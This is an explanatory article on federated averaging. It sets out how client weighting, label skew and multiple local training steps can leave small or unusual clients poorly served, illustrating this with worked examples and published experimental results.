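# Federated averaging and fairness between clients with different data

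## How federated averaging builds one model from many clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, without gathering the data in one place. The clients may be phones, hospitals or banks; EDPS's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, counts both "devices or entities" as possible sources of data. A server sends the clients a shared model, and they train it on their own data and send back the trained model but not the data. The best-known rule for combining the returned models is federated averaging, or FedAvg, in which the server takes their weighted average. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) introduced both the algorithm and the name federated learning.

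At the end of training, every client gets the same model. This matters little when the clients' data are similar, but when they differ, the model can do well on the combined data and badly for particular clients, often those with few or unusual examples. Researchers who work on fairness between clients study how big these gaps are, which of them count as unfair, and what can close them. The answers depend a good deal on the details of the averaging.

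### The setting and the objective

FedAvg makes sense only when clients keep their data and communication is scarce. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists cost, privacy and regulation as reasons for keeping medical records where they are. A phone may take part only while it is charging and on Wi-Fi, and it uploads slowly, but a few extra passes over its own few hundred examples require very little computation. McMahan and colleagues therefore counted the rounds that training took, a round being one cycle of sending the model out, training locally and averaging, and looked for ways to make more progress in each round.

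Suppose there are K clients. Client k holds n_k examples, and n is the total over all clients. The local loss F_k(w) is the average error of model w on client k's data. FedAvg aims for the w that minimises

f(w) = Σ_k (n_k/n) F_k(w)

The factor n_k/n is the client weight, p_k. Since F_k is the mean error over client k's n_k examples, multiplying it by n_k/n gives the sum of those errors divided by n. Adding these terms across clients makes f the mean error over all n examples, which is the same objective as if all the data were stored in one place. A hospital with 1% of the records has a weight of 1%, regardless of how much its patients differ from those at other hospitals.

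Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for minimising such a function. It takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the error on that batch fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction and repeats the process with another batch. The learning rate, η, scales the length of each step.

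### One round, step by step

A round of FedAvg has three main settings: the client fraction C, the number of local epochs E (an epoch is one full pass over a client's data) and the batch size B.

1. The server picks C × K clients at random, and at least one.
2. It sends each of them the current model w.
3. Each chosen client splits its examples into batches of size B and runs SGD over them, one step per batch, going through its data E times.
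4. Each chosen client sends its trained model w_k back to the server.
5. The server replaces w with the average of the returned models, weighting each one by its client's number of examples.

Client k takes about E × n_k / B local steps. With E = 5 and B = 10, a client with 600 examples takes 300 steps before it sends its update, and a client with 60 examples takes 30. A large client therefore has both a larger weight and more steps to change the model, so n_k/n does not fully describe its influence.

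At one end of the range of settings, FedAvg is nothing new. Let every client take part (C = 1), treat all its data as a single batch and take one step. Client k then returns

w_k = w − η ∇F_k(w)

where ∇F_k(w) is the gradient of its local loss. The weights n_k/n add up to 1, so the server's average is

Σ_k (n_k/n) w_k = w − η Σ_k (n_k/n) ∇F_k(w) = w − η ∇f(w)

This is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data, so it gives the same result as central training without moving any examples off the clients. McMahan and colleagues call this one-step version FedSGD and use it as their baseline. They also use it with C below 1, where the step uses only the chosen clients' data.

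In FedAvg itself, clients take more than one local step before their models are averaged. From the second step on, each client computes its gradient at a different point, so the identity above no longer holds. Clients with different data then move towards their own optima and away from the shared one, which researchers call client drift.

The server averages the clients' parameter values, weighting each client by its share of the training examples. Suppose a model has a single parameter and two clients, one with 300 examples and the other with 100. The clients return values of 2.0 and 6.0, and their weights are 300/400 and 100/400, so the server sets the parameter to 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 6.0 = 3.0. An unweighted mean would be 4.0. For a real network, the server repeats this calculation for each of perhaps millions of parameters.

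The pseudocode in earlier versions of the paper had an error in this step. It had the server add up (n_k/n) w_k over all K clients, although only the chosen ones had trained. Suppose the example has a third client, which holds 600 examples and does not take part in the round. Adding up the two returned models with n = 1,000 gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1 and an "average" of 1.2, which is lower than either client's value. In the corrected version, McMahan and colleagues divide by the number of examples that the round's participants hold, here 400, and the average is 3.0 again.

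Flower is an open-source framework for federated learning. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025), the server samples a fraction of the connected clients, discards any reply that carries an error, and averages the rest in proportion to the number of examples each client reports. A client whose training fails halfway therefore has no weight in that round, and the other clients' weights increase to compensate. Vector Institute's *Source code for fl4health.strategies.aggregate_utils*, part of a library for health research, also weights by sample counts by default but has an option to use the unweighted mean.

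Averaging the parameters of two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad one, because the loss can be high between two low points. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own random sample of 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, the average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Every FedAvg round starts from one shared model, so the researchers expected averaging to work there too. However, both samples came from the same distribution, so the experiment does not show what happens when one network is trained only on zeros and ones and the other only on eights and nines.

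### How clients' data can differ

Clients' data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each client's dataset is then a small random sample of all the clients' data, and the clients differ only by chance. Data that fail this condition are called non-IID, a term that covers some quite different situations.

Under label skew, clients hold the classes in different proportions. For example, wildlife cameras in Kenya and Norway photograph different animals. Under quantity skew, clients hold different amounts of data. Under feature skew, inputs with the same label look different from client to client, as when two people write the digit 7 with different slants or two hospitals scan the same organ on different machines. In a harder case, clients would label the same input differently, as when two readers disagree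 on whether a review is positive. A single model given only the review cannot match both readers' labels.

Real clients usually differ in several of these ways at once. A specialist clinic may have fewer patients than a general hospital, different diseases and older equipment, so if the shared model performs badly there, it is hard to tell which difference caused the problem. This is one reason so many experiments use artificial clients. Label skew is the easiest difference to create because every image in a standard dataset is already labeled with its class, and researchers commonly create it in two ways.

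### Two ways to simulate label skew

McMahan and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They sorted the images by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients. Each client therefore had 600 images, usually of just two digits, though about one client in ten got both shards from the same digit. For the IID comparison, they shuffled the images before giving 600 to each client. They called the sorted split pathological and used it as a stress test to see how badly the algorithm would break.

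Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, thought sorted splits somewhat unrealistic and wanted to vary the differences between clients gradually. Extending an idea of Yurochkin and colleagues, they drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative proportions that add up to 1. A concentration parameter, α, controls how much the mixes vary. As α grows without limit, every client gets the overall class mix, and as α shrinks towards 0, each client holds images of only one class. They applied this method to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave 500 training images to each of 100 clients at eight different values of α.

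The value of α determines how often two random images from the same client show the same class. For ten equally common classes and this recipe, the probability is (1 + α/10)/(1 + α).

| α | Chance that two images from one client share a class | What a typical client holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | almost nothing but one class |
| 1 | 55% | a few classes, one or two of them dominant |
| 10 | 18% | most or all classes, in uneven amounts |
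| 100 | 11% | close to a tenth of each class |

The figure is 10% for IID clients and about 55% for the sorted MNIST shards. By this measure, the "pathological" split is roughly as skewed as a Dirichlet split with α = 1, and other Dirichlet splits can be considerably more skewed.

Many later experimenters reverse the procedure. For each class, they draw proportions over the clients and divide that class's images accordingly. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026), on training with little memory on small devices, and *FedAgain* (2026), on recognising kidney stones, both use this method. Clients then differ in how many images they hold as well as in which ones, so the method produces quantity skew along with label skew. In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), α = 0.05 leaves clients with only two or three classes, while α = 5 gives a more balanced mix. *FedAgain* uses α = 0.5,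 which should make the clients' data challenging but still workable.

The two versions are easy to confuse. *Q-LocalAdam* says that as α goes to 0, each client receives a single class. That is right for Hsu and colleagues' recipe. But when the experimenter divides up the data one class at a time, each class goes whole to a single client in that limit, so with ten classes and 100 clients, at least 90 clients get nothing. The scales also differ. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten classes their α = 1 means 0.1 per class, whereas the class-by-class papers use the full α for every client. Two papers that both report α = 0.5 may therefore have tested rather different degrees of skew.

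### The founding experiments

On MNIST, McMahan and colleagues trained a convolutional network (a standard design for images) with about 1.7 million parameters. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. They measured how many rounds the model needed to reach 99% test accuracy, and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting.

| Method | E | B | Rounds on IID data | Rounds on label-sorted data |
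|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD (one step) | 1 | all data | 626 | 483 |
| FedAvg | 5 | all data | 179 | 1,000 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 50 | 65 | 600 |
| FedAvg | 20 | all data | 234 | 672 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 10 | 34 | 350 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 50 | 29 | 334 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 50 | 32 | 426 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 10 | 20 | 229 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 10 | 18 | 173 |

On IID data, the extra local work greatly reduces the number of training rounds. With E = 5 and B = 10, the network needs 20 rounds, compared with 626 for the one-step baseline. On label-sorted data, the same setting needs 229 rounds and the baseline needs 483. Three of the FedAvg settings are slower than the baseline on this data, and the slowest, with five full-batch steps per round, needs 1,000 rounds. Sorting the data did not slow down the baseline, which suggests that the slowdown comes from combining different data with many local steps.

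McMahan and colleagues found the results in this table impressive. Averaging had helped even though the models had trained on entirely different pairs of digits, which could have made training diverge. They called this "strong evidence for the robustness of this approach". In extra runs with clients of unequal size, the task was slightly easier for FedAvg.

Their second test was more realistic. They took the complete works of Shakespeare, made each of the 1,146 speaking roles with at least two lines a client, and trained a network to predict the next character. With E = 5 and B = 10, it reached 54% accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when they reshuffled the same text into equal IID clients. They conjectured that the natural, uneven split trained faster because some roles have large datasets, on which long local training is especially valuable. That is plausible, but if it is right,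 much of the progress came from the long roles, and we can learn little about the short ones from the speed of training.

The largest experiment trained a next-word prediction model on 10 million social-media posts from more than 500,000 authors, with each author as a client. FedAvg reached 10.5% accuracy after 35 rounds, while FedSGD needed 820 rounds to reach the same accuracy.

"Robustness" may be too strong a word, because MNIST is an easy dataset and McMahan and colleagues used only IID clients in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Hsu and colleagues later ran nearly the same network on CIFAR-10 with label skew. With five of 100 clients per round and one local epoch, accuracy fell to around 35% at the skewed end, against 86% for central training. Adding momentum at the server, which means moving the model by a running accumulation of past updates, kept accuracy above 75%. Label skew can therefore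 seriously reduce even average accuracy, though better optimisation can recover some of the loss. Hsu and colleagues also found that training became more volatile as the skew grew. The MNIST round counts would not show such swings, because McMahan and colleagues recorded when the best accuracy so far first crossed the target.

This evidence has a larger gap concerning fairness between clients. McMahan and colleagues reported pooled accuracy, measured on one test set for everybody, and gave no accuracy per client. An MNIST client might hold only threes and sevens, but the model's score comes from all ten digits. A model that misread a tenth of the sevens and made no other errors would score 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit, but 95% for a client whose images are half sevens. In the Shakespeare experiment, they set aside the last fifth of each role's lines for testing, so they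 could have computed a score for every role. Instead they gave a single figure, in which Hamlet counts for far more than a messenger with two lines. They tested the next-word model on posts by authors who had not been clients, which is a sensible way to check whether a model generalises to new people but can't show which participants it served badly. Hsu and colleagues also reported accuracy on a common test set, with equal shares of all ten classes, a mix that hardly any of their skewed clients had.

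### Use in 2025 and 2026

FedAvg and its relatives have since moved into products, hospitals and, in altered form, the training of large language models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list word prediction, emoji suggestions and smart replies on Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and joint training by banks on fraud data as uses of federated learning. They also report that phones no longer train models in Google's new production system for its Gboard keyboard. Instead, phones upload encrypted examples, and training runs on servers, inside secure hardware that can decrypt the data only for programs open to public inspection. In one 38-day run of the older system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed. For language models, a method called DiLoCo has separate groups of chips train alone and then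 merge their models. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), it was inspired by federated averaging but runs hundreds of local steps between merges. A Google team describes a version that tolerates hardware failures in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The clients in DiLoCo are usually one company's machines, so it does not matter if the model suits one of them less. It does matter in medicine, where the clients are institutions with patients. For *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), centres in Heidelberg and Utrecht trained a shared model that outlines organs for children's radiotherapy, passing the model weights through a cloud drive because firewalls blocked a direct connection. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that one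 hospital with outdated data or different preprocessing can make the whole workflow unreliable, and Boutros warns biomedical users that federated training may bring "unexpected imbalances in model accuracy".

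## Why a weighted average can fail small or unusual clients

FedAvg can serve a client badly even when every client's data are clean and training goes smoothly. The usual argument for this has four steps:

1. FedAvg minimises a weighted mean of the clients' losses.
2. Different clients have different best models.
3. No single model can match every client's best one.
4. The weights therefore decide which clients bear the loss.

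Step 1 is true by definition, because FedAvg starts from the objective f(w) = Σ_k p_k F_k(w). Steps 2 and 3 are claims about data and models that hold for some groups of clients but not others. Step 4 follows if steps 2 and 3 hold and if training also gets close to the minimum of f.

### Ten clients and one parameter

Suppose the model is a single number w, and a client's loss is (w − c)², where c is the value that suits that client best. Ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine of them have c = 0 and the tenth has c = 1. The average loss is

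f(w) = 0.9 w² + 0.1 (w − 1)²

The slope of the average loss is 2w − 0.2, so the average is lowest at w = 0.1. There, the nine clients each have a loss of 0.01 and the tenth has a loss of 0.81, which is 81 times as much. The average loss is 0.09, and someone who saw only that figure would not notice a problem.

The tenth client does influence the result. At w = 0.1, a small increase in w would lower its loss nine times as fast as it would raise the loss of any other client, but there are nine others, so the effects cancel. The weighted gradients also cancel at the minimum of any weighted mean of smooth losses, where Σ_k p_k ∇F_k(w) = 0. A client with a small weight can balance the rest only if its own gradient is steep, which in this example means that w is far from that client's optimum.

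At w = 0.5, every client would have a loss of 0.25. This is the minimax choice, which makes the largest client loss as small as possible, but it raises the total loss over the ten clients from 0.9 to 2.5.

The tenth client here is unusual but not small. If one client with 900 examples replaces the nine similar clients, and the odd client has 100, the weights n_k/n are 0.9 and 0.1. The objective f is the same whether the 900 examples belong to nine clients or to one, so its minimum is still at w = 0.1. If the odd client has 10 examples and the other has 990, the minimum moves to w = 0.01, where the odd client's loss is 0.98. Its loss would have been 1.00 if it had not taken part in training and had used the other client's model.

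Giving every client the same weight, the obvious remedy, changes the result in only one of these two cases. With two clients of unequal size, equal weights move the minimum to w = 0.5, where each client's loss is 0.25. The ten clients already have equal weights, so nothing changes.

### Label skew and ambiguous inputs

The example assumed that clients have different optima, but this is less obvious under label skew. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) defines label skew as a difference between clients in P_k(y), the share of each class y at client k, while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within a class, stays the same. For example, pneumonia would look the same on every hospital's X-rays, but some hospitals would see more of it. It is not clear why these hospitals should need different models.

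The reason comes from Bayes' rule. The best prediction for an input x depends on the probability of each class given that input, which is

P_k(y | x) = P(x | y) P_k(y) / Σ_l P(x | l) P_k(l)

where the sum runs over all classes l. The client's class proportions P_k(y) appear in this formula, so two clients can need different predictions for the same input.

Suppose 90% of patients at a specialist clinic have a disease, compared with 10% at a screening centre. Both examine a scan with a faint shadow that is equally common among ill and healthy people. The scan gives no information about whether the patient is ill, so the probability of illness is 90% at the clinic and 10% at the centre. The best answer is therefore "ill" at the clinic and "healthy" at the centre, but a model that receives only the scan must give the same answer at both. If it answers "ill", it is wrong for 10% of such scans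 at the clinic and 90% at the centre.

The clinic and the centre disagree only about ambiguous scans. At each client, the odds that a patient with a given scan is ill are the overall odds of illness among its patients (9 to 1 or 1 to 9) multiplied by how many times as common that scan is among the ill as among the healthy. The clinic and the centre therefore reach the same answer when a scan is more than nine times as common in one group as in the other. More extreme class proportions would widen the range of scans on which they disagree.

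The weights determine which client the shared model fits worse. If the clinic has three times as many scans as the centre, then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of patients in the pooled data are ill, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives the faint shadow a 70% chance of illness. The loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class (natural logarithms throughout). On these scans the clinic's expected loss is 0.44 and the centre's is 1.12. Each could have had a loss of 0.33 with a prediction suited to its own patients.

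*CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training models to resist manipulated inputs, proves more generally that if clients have different class proportions and every class can produce the same set of inputs, then P_k(y | x) differs between clients for at least some inputs. It also shows that locally trained models do not converge to the same parameters, however much data each client has.

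### When one model can serve everyone

Chen and colleagues' condition fails when the classes are cleanly separable. If no ill person's scan looks like a healthy person's, then for any given scan only one class has a non-zero P(x | y). The class proportions therefore cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the probability of illness given the scan is 0 or 1 at every client. A model flexible enough to learn the boundary can classify every client's scans correctly, whatever weights are used in the average.

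On MNIST, a client with only threes and sevens loses nothing if the model also recognises the other eight digits, so a single model with 99% accuracy on all ten was nearly as good as possible for most clients. FedAvg therefore probably needed extra rounds on label-sorted data because of the training process rather than because clients needed different models.

Some papers assume that the clients' best predictions do not conflict. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) defines label skew as different class proportions with the same P(y | x) at every client. With two classes, these conditions are compatible with a shared P(x | y) only if the classes do not overlap. Whether the clients' best predictions conflict can therefore depend on which definition of "label skew" a paper uses.

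Whether classes overlap also depends on the model. People can tell a cat from a dog in most photographs, but a small network confuses many of them. When it can't tell, the best guess again depends on the client's mix of cats and dogs. The network that Hsu and colleagues used reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with central training, so there were still many images it couldn't reliably classify. A flexible network can also do better than the scan example suggests if it can detect where an input came from. For example, if the clinic's scanner leaves a recognisable texture, one network can learn a separate rule for each scanner.

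If only the class proportions differ, clients can correct the shared model's predictions themselves. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) starts from this correction. The client multiplies the predicted probability of each class by that class's share in its own data, divides by the class's share in the training data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the faint shadow, the screening centre gets 0.7 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.1 for "ill" and 0.3 × 0.9/0.3 = 0.9 for "healthy", which are the probabilities it needs. The correction becomes unstable or impossible when a client has no examples of some classes. It also makes the model less of a shared one, since each client now predicts differently.

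Corrections of this kind don't help when clients label the same input differently for reasons other than class proportions, as when two readers disagree about a review. *Advances and Open Problems* suggests that personalization, which gives different clients different versions of the model, may be essential in such cases.

### Conflict between updates

Many researchers look for conflict in the updates that clients send to the server, since these are easy to compare. Two updates conflict if they point in partly opposite directions. A common explanation is that averaging conflicting updates harms some clients, and several methods try to remove the conflict first.

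Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, using CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and Dirichlet label skew (α = 0.5). They trained with UPGrad, a rule that adjusts the average until it conflicts with no client's update, and found that 57% of client pairs conflicted in a typical round. When they trained with FedAvg's plain weighted mean instead, the mean conflicted with at least one client's update in only 7% of rounds. Most pairs of updates can conflict even when the average conflicts with none of them, partly because the average includes each client's own update, which cannot conflict with itself.

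The 7% figure probably understates the harm, because a client's update comes from a whole epoch of local training and can point in quite a different direction from its true gradient. Gwardys and colleagues also checked the true gradients and found that the averaged step conflicted with those of about seven of the 20 clients in the first round, where all methods start from the same model.

Updates that help every client during training are also weak evidence that the final model will suit them all. In the one-parameter example, suppose training starts at w = −1. Every step towards 0 helps all ten clients, and the nine clients' losses start to rise only after w passes 0. The CIFAR-10 models in this experiment had reached about 57% accuracy after 60 rounds, so training may have stopped well before the clients' interests diverged.

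### A gap that more data cannot close

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) proved in *Agnostic Federated Learning* that averaging can leave a client worse off than necessary even with unlimited data. A small client might also do badly just because it has too few examples to learn its distribution from.

Their proof uses one input, two labels and two clients. Since every example has the same input, a model is just a probability p that the label is 1. At client A the label is always 1. At client B it is 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. The clients have equal weights, so label 1 makes up three quarters of the pooled data, and the average cross-entropy loss is

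f(p) = ¾ log(1/p) + ¼ log(1/(1 − p))

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, so the minimum is at p = ¾. Client A's loss is then log(4/3), and client B's is ½ log(4/3) + ½ log 4 = log(4/√3).

The larger of the two losses is smallest at p = ½, where both clients' losses are log 2. No other p can bring the larger loss below log 2, because client B's loss is never lower than that.

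| Model | Loss of client A | Loss of client B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ¾ (lowest average) | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 | log(4/√3) ≈ 0.84 | 0.56 |
| p = ½ (lowest worst loss) | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 |

Averaging therefore leaves the worst-off client with an avoidable extra loss of log(2/√3), or about 0.14. The calculation uses the true distributions, so more data would not change this loss.

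The proposition is correct, but it is a weaker case against averaging than it may seem. Client B's labels are coin tosses, so no model could achieve a loss below 0.69 for it, whereas client A's loss could be zero. The averaged model's loss is 0.14 above the lowest possible for client B and 0.29 above it for client A, so it arguably treats client A worse. The alternative removes client B's excess loss of 0.14 but more than doubles client A's loss. Whether this is fairer depends on whether fairness concerns a client's total loss or only the avoidable part, and definitions of fairness between clients differ on this.

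### Which data the model is for

Mohri and colleagues also question whether the pooled data should be the training target. They describe the data on which people will use the model as a mixture Σ_k λ_k D_k, where D_k is client k's distribution and λ_k is its share of future use. Size-weighted training assumes that λ_k = n_k/n, but n_k may reflect how often a phone was available for training rather than how much its owner will use the model.

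Mohri and colleagues give the example of a developer who can reach many expensive phones, 70% of whose users are technical, but only a few cheaper phones, 5% of whose users are technical. If 90% of the training data came from the expensive phones, and every user supplied the same amount, technical users would account for 63.5% of the data. Yet most people who will use the model own the cheaper phones, where only 5% of users are technical. Mohri and colleagues propose preparing the model for every possible mixture of client data, which leads to minimax training.

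The average is the right target if future use matches the pooled data. Suppose a company uses one model in all its branches, the branches handle cases in the same proportions as in training, and a mistake does the same harm everywhere. The size-weighted average then minimises the expected harm. Mohri and colleagues' own theory is consistent with this, because their guarantees reduce to the standard ones for ordinary supervised learning when the pooled mixture is the only target.

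This is a good defence when one party bears all the losses, but it is much less convincing when the clients are separate parties. A hospital will use the model on its own patients, so the mixture that matters to it puts all the weight on its own distribution. Accurate diagnoses elsewhere do not help its patients when their own diagnoses are wrong. The phone example and the reply to it are both about predicting the overall mix of future cases correctly, but even a perfect prediction would leave the tenth client in the one-parameter example with a loss of 0.81.

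### Equal weight for every client

Reliability is another reason developers weight by size. *FedVG* (2026) calls size weights reasonable when clients are alike, because larger datasets usually give more reliable local models, but notes that size may not indicate quality when clients differ. According to *Federated Automatic Differentiation* (2023), certain privacy mechanisms need equal weights, because these make it easier to limit one client's influence on the average.

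Michieli and Ozay argue in *Are All Users Treated Fairly in Federated Learning Systems?* that equal weights are fairer. Their method, FairAvg, is FedAvg except that each of the m clients in a round gets weight 1/m, regardless of its number of examples. With ten clients per round, this raised final accuracy on a synthetic dataset from 70.6% to 78.9%. On the four other datasets, the two methods' final accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, and FedAvg's was slightly higher on three.

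FairAvg's advantage was larger on some datasets when only two clients took part in each round. In that setting, FairAvg raised accuracy on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, from 66.2% to 70.9%. Michieli and Ozay attribute this to clients with many examples of few classes, which can pull the size-weighted model towards those classes, particularly when few others take part. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Clients in the synthetic data held at most four of ten classes, while some roles in the Shakespeare data, where FairAvg did not help, used up to 61 of 80 text characters.

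By "fair", Michieli and Ozay mean that clients contribute equally to the model. They report the shared model's accuracy overall, not for each client, so they do not show that small clients got a better model. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) make the per-client comparison in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. They applied the weights by choosing clients for each round either in proportion to their data or with equal probability, and measured worst-10% accuracy, the mean accuracy for the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy. The averages in the table count every example equally.

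| Dataset | Average, size weights | Average, equal weights | Worst-10%, size weights | Worst-10%, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 80.8% | 82.2% | 18.8% | 30.0% |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3% | 86.8% | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| Tweets | 65.1% | 66.6% | 15.9% | 21.1% |
| Shakespeare | 51.1% | 50.9% | 39.7% | 41.0% |

Weighting clients equally helped the worst-served clients on all four datasets and lowered average accuracy little or not at all, but most of the gap between clients remained. The gain on Shakespeare was smaller than the variation between runs, and Twitter accounts had only about five test tweets each on average, so the accuracy for any single account is very noisy.

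Giving clients equal weights is often not enough, as the vehicle data show. The 23 sensors hold roughly similar amounts of data, about 1,900 examples each, so equal weights hardly differ from size weights. The badly served sensors are unusual rather than small, like the tenth client in the one-parameter example. Li and colleagues write that equal weighting can bias the model towards "commonly occurring devices". With q-FFL, an objective that gives more weight to clients with high losses, they raised worst-10% accuracy on the vehicle data to 69.9% without lowering the average. A model that served those sensors much better was therefore possible, and FedAvg failed to produce it because of how it weighted the clients.

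Equal weights also have a statistical drawback, because they make the model depend heavily on the few examples of small clients. In Mohri and colleagues' bound on how far a model's true loss can exceed its training loss, one term grows with the square root of Σ_k λ_k²/n_k, where λ_k is now the weight of client k in training. For the two clients with 900 and 100 examples, size weights make the sum 1/1,000, as if all the examples came from one source. Equal weights make it 0.25/900 + 0.25/100 = 1/360, so for this term the 1,000 examples count as only 360. The bound is only an upper limit, but Li and colleagues' results show the same tendency. On the Shakespeare data, equal weights raised worst-10% accuracy by 7.7 points on the training text and by 1.3 points on the test text. On the synthetic data, the gains were 19 and 11 points. Li and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to clients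 with few examples, learning the peculiarities of those examples instead of general patterns.

Gwardys and colleagues also tried equal weights. When they weighted clients by size, the smaller half of their CIFAR-10 clients had 34% of the total weight, and equal weights raised this to 50%. Accuracy on the common test set rose by 0.96 percentage points. It rose by 1.37 points on a dataset of pet photographs, though that set-up left a fifth of the training images unused. They could not detect an improvement for the worst-served client in either case.

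A medical example suggests that the weights in the objective may not be the main problem. In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*, Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (2025) treated four public collections of brain recordings as four hospitals. The model classified two-second segments as coming from either the hour before a seizure or a normal period. The two classes are about equally common, so guessing gives roughly 50% accuracy.

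| Dataset | Share of all examples | FedAvg, size weights | FedAvg, equal weights | One model trained on the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT (mostly children) | 77% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| Siena (adults) | 10% | 58.9% | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| NCH (mostly children, sleep studies) | 8% | 50.6% | 55.4% | 66.4% |
| Helsinki (newborns) | 6% | 50.8% | 53.8% | 91.9% |

When clients were weighted by dataset size, FedAvg did very well on the dominant dataset and no better than guessing on the two smallest. The weights seem to have determined which clients the model served poorly. Pooled accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since it was 80.8% for FedAvg and 81.2% for the model trained on the pooled data.

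But the last column does not fit that explanation. Training on the pooled data also gives every example the same weight, so it has the same objective as size-weighted FedAvg, yet it reached 91.9% at Helsinki. A model trained only on Helsinki's data reached 96.4%, so sharing a model accounts for only 4.5 of the roughly 45 points that Helsinki lost under FedAvg. Using equal weights recovered only three of those 45 points.

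Baykara and colleagues got much better results by changing the local training. In an ordinary round, CHB-MIT's client trains on nearly 14 times as many examples as Helsinki's. They instead had each client draw 10,000 random examples per round and averaged the models with equal weights. Accuracy rose to 81.7% at Helsinki and 68.7% at NCH, while CHB-MIT still had 81.5%. When each client drew 40,000 examples, again with equal weights, Helsinki's accuracy fell back to 69.8%. So the amount of training between averages made a large difference even when every client did the same amount.

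## How local training and client selection change the effective weights

The weights in FedAvg's objective describe a client's influence only if training gets close to the minimum of that objective, which it may not do with several local steps per round. The earlier seizure data gave some evidence of this, since size-weighted FedAvg did far worse at Helsinki than training on the pooled data, which has the same objective. Both local training and uneven participation can shift a client's influence away from its nominal weight p_k, often to the disadvantage of small clients.

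### Where FedAvg settles

Suppose again that the model is a single number w. Client k's loss is now

F_k(w) = (a_k/2)(w − c_k)²

where c_k is the value that suits the client best and a_k is the curvature, which determines how steeply the loss rises on either side of c_k. In linear regression, for example, clients whose inputs have larger values have a higher curvature.

The gradient is a_k(w − c_k), so a local step with learning rate η multiplies the client's distance from its own optimum by 1 − ηa_k. After t steps, client k returns

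w_k = c_k + (1 − ηa_k)^t (w − c_k)

The server averages these values with weights p_k. The model stops changing when the average equals the w that the server sent out, which happens at

w = Σ_k p_k(1 − (1 − ηa_k)^t) c_k / Σ_k p_k(1 − (1 − ηa_k)^t)

The objective Σ_k p_k F_k(w) has its minimum where the weighted gradients cancel, at

w = Σ_k p_k a_k c_k / Σ_k p_k a_k

FedAvg therefore gives c_k a weight of p_k(1 − (1 − ηa_k)^t), while the true minimum gives it p_k a_k. With one local step, FedAvg's weight is ηp_k a_k. Since η is the same for every client, it cancels, and the two results agree. With very many steps, every client reaches its own optimum in each round, and FedAvg settles at the p_k-weighted average of those optima. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, derive the same result for models with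 many parameters, where matrices replace a_k.

Suppose two clients have equal weights and a learning rate of 0.05. Client A has a = 1 and c = 0, and client B has a = 10 and c = 1.

| Local steps per round | Model settles at | Loss of client A | Loss of client B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
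| 100 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.24 | 0.68 |

Client B's loss is ten times as steep, so the objective's minimum is close to B's optimum. But B halves its distance to that optimum with every local step and has nearly reached it after five or six. Client A moves more slowly and continues throughout the round, covering 64% of the distance to its own optimum by step 20. The server then averages the two positions regardless of how much each client's loss fell. As a result, B's loss is about 18 times its value at the objective's minimum, and the average loss is double its minimum.

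This is client drift, which Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) describe in *SCAFFOLD* as the server's updates moving toward the average of the clients' optima instead of the optimum of the average loss. A lower learning rate reduces the problem but slows training. With η = 0.005 and 20 steps, the model settles at 0.87, but each round closes only 37% of the remaining distance, compared with 82% at η = 0.05. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some slowdown is unavoidable. Even if every client takes part and computes exact gradients, FedAvg's error on some simple bowl-shaped losses shrinks no faster than 1/R² after R rounds, while ordinary gradient descent shrinks its error by a constant factor in each round.

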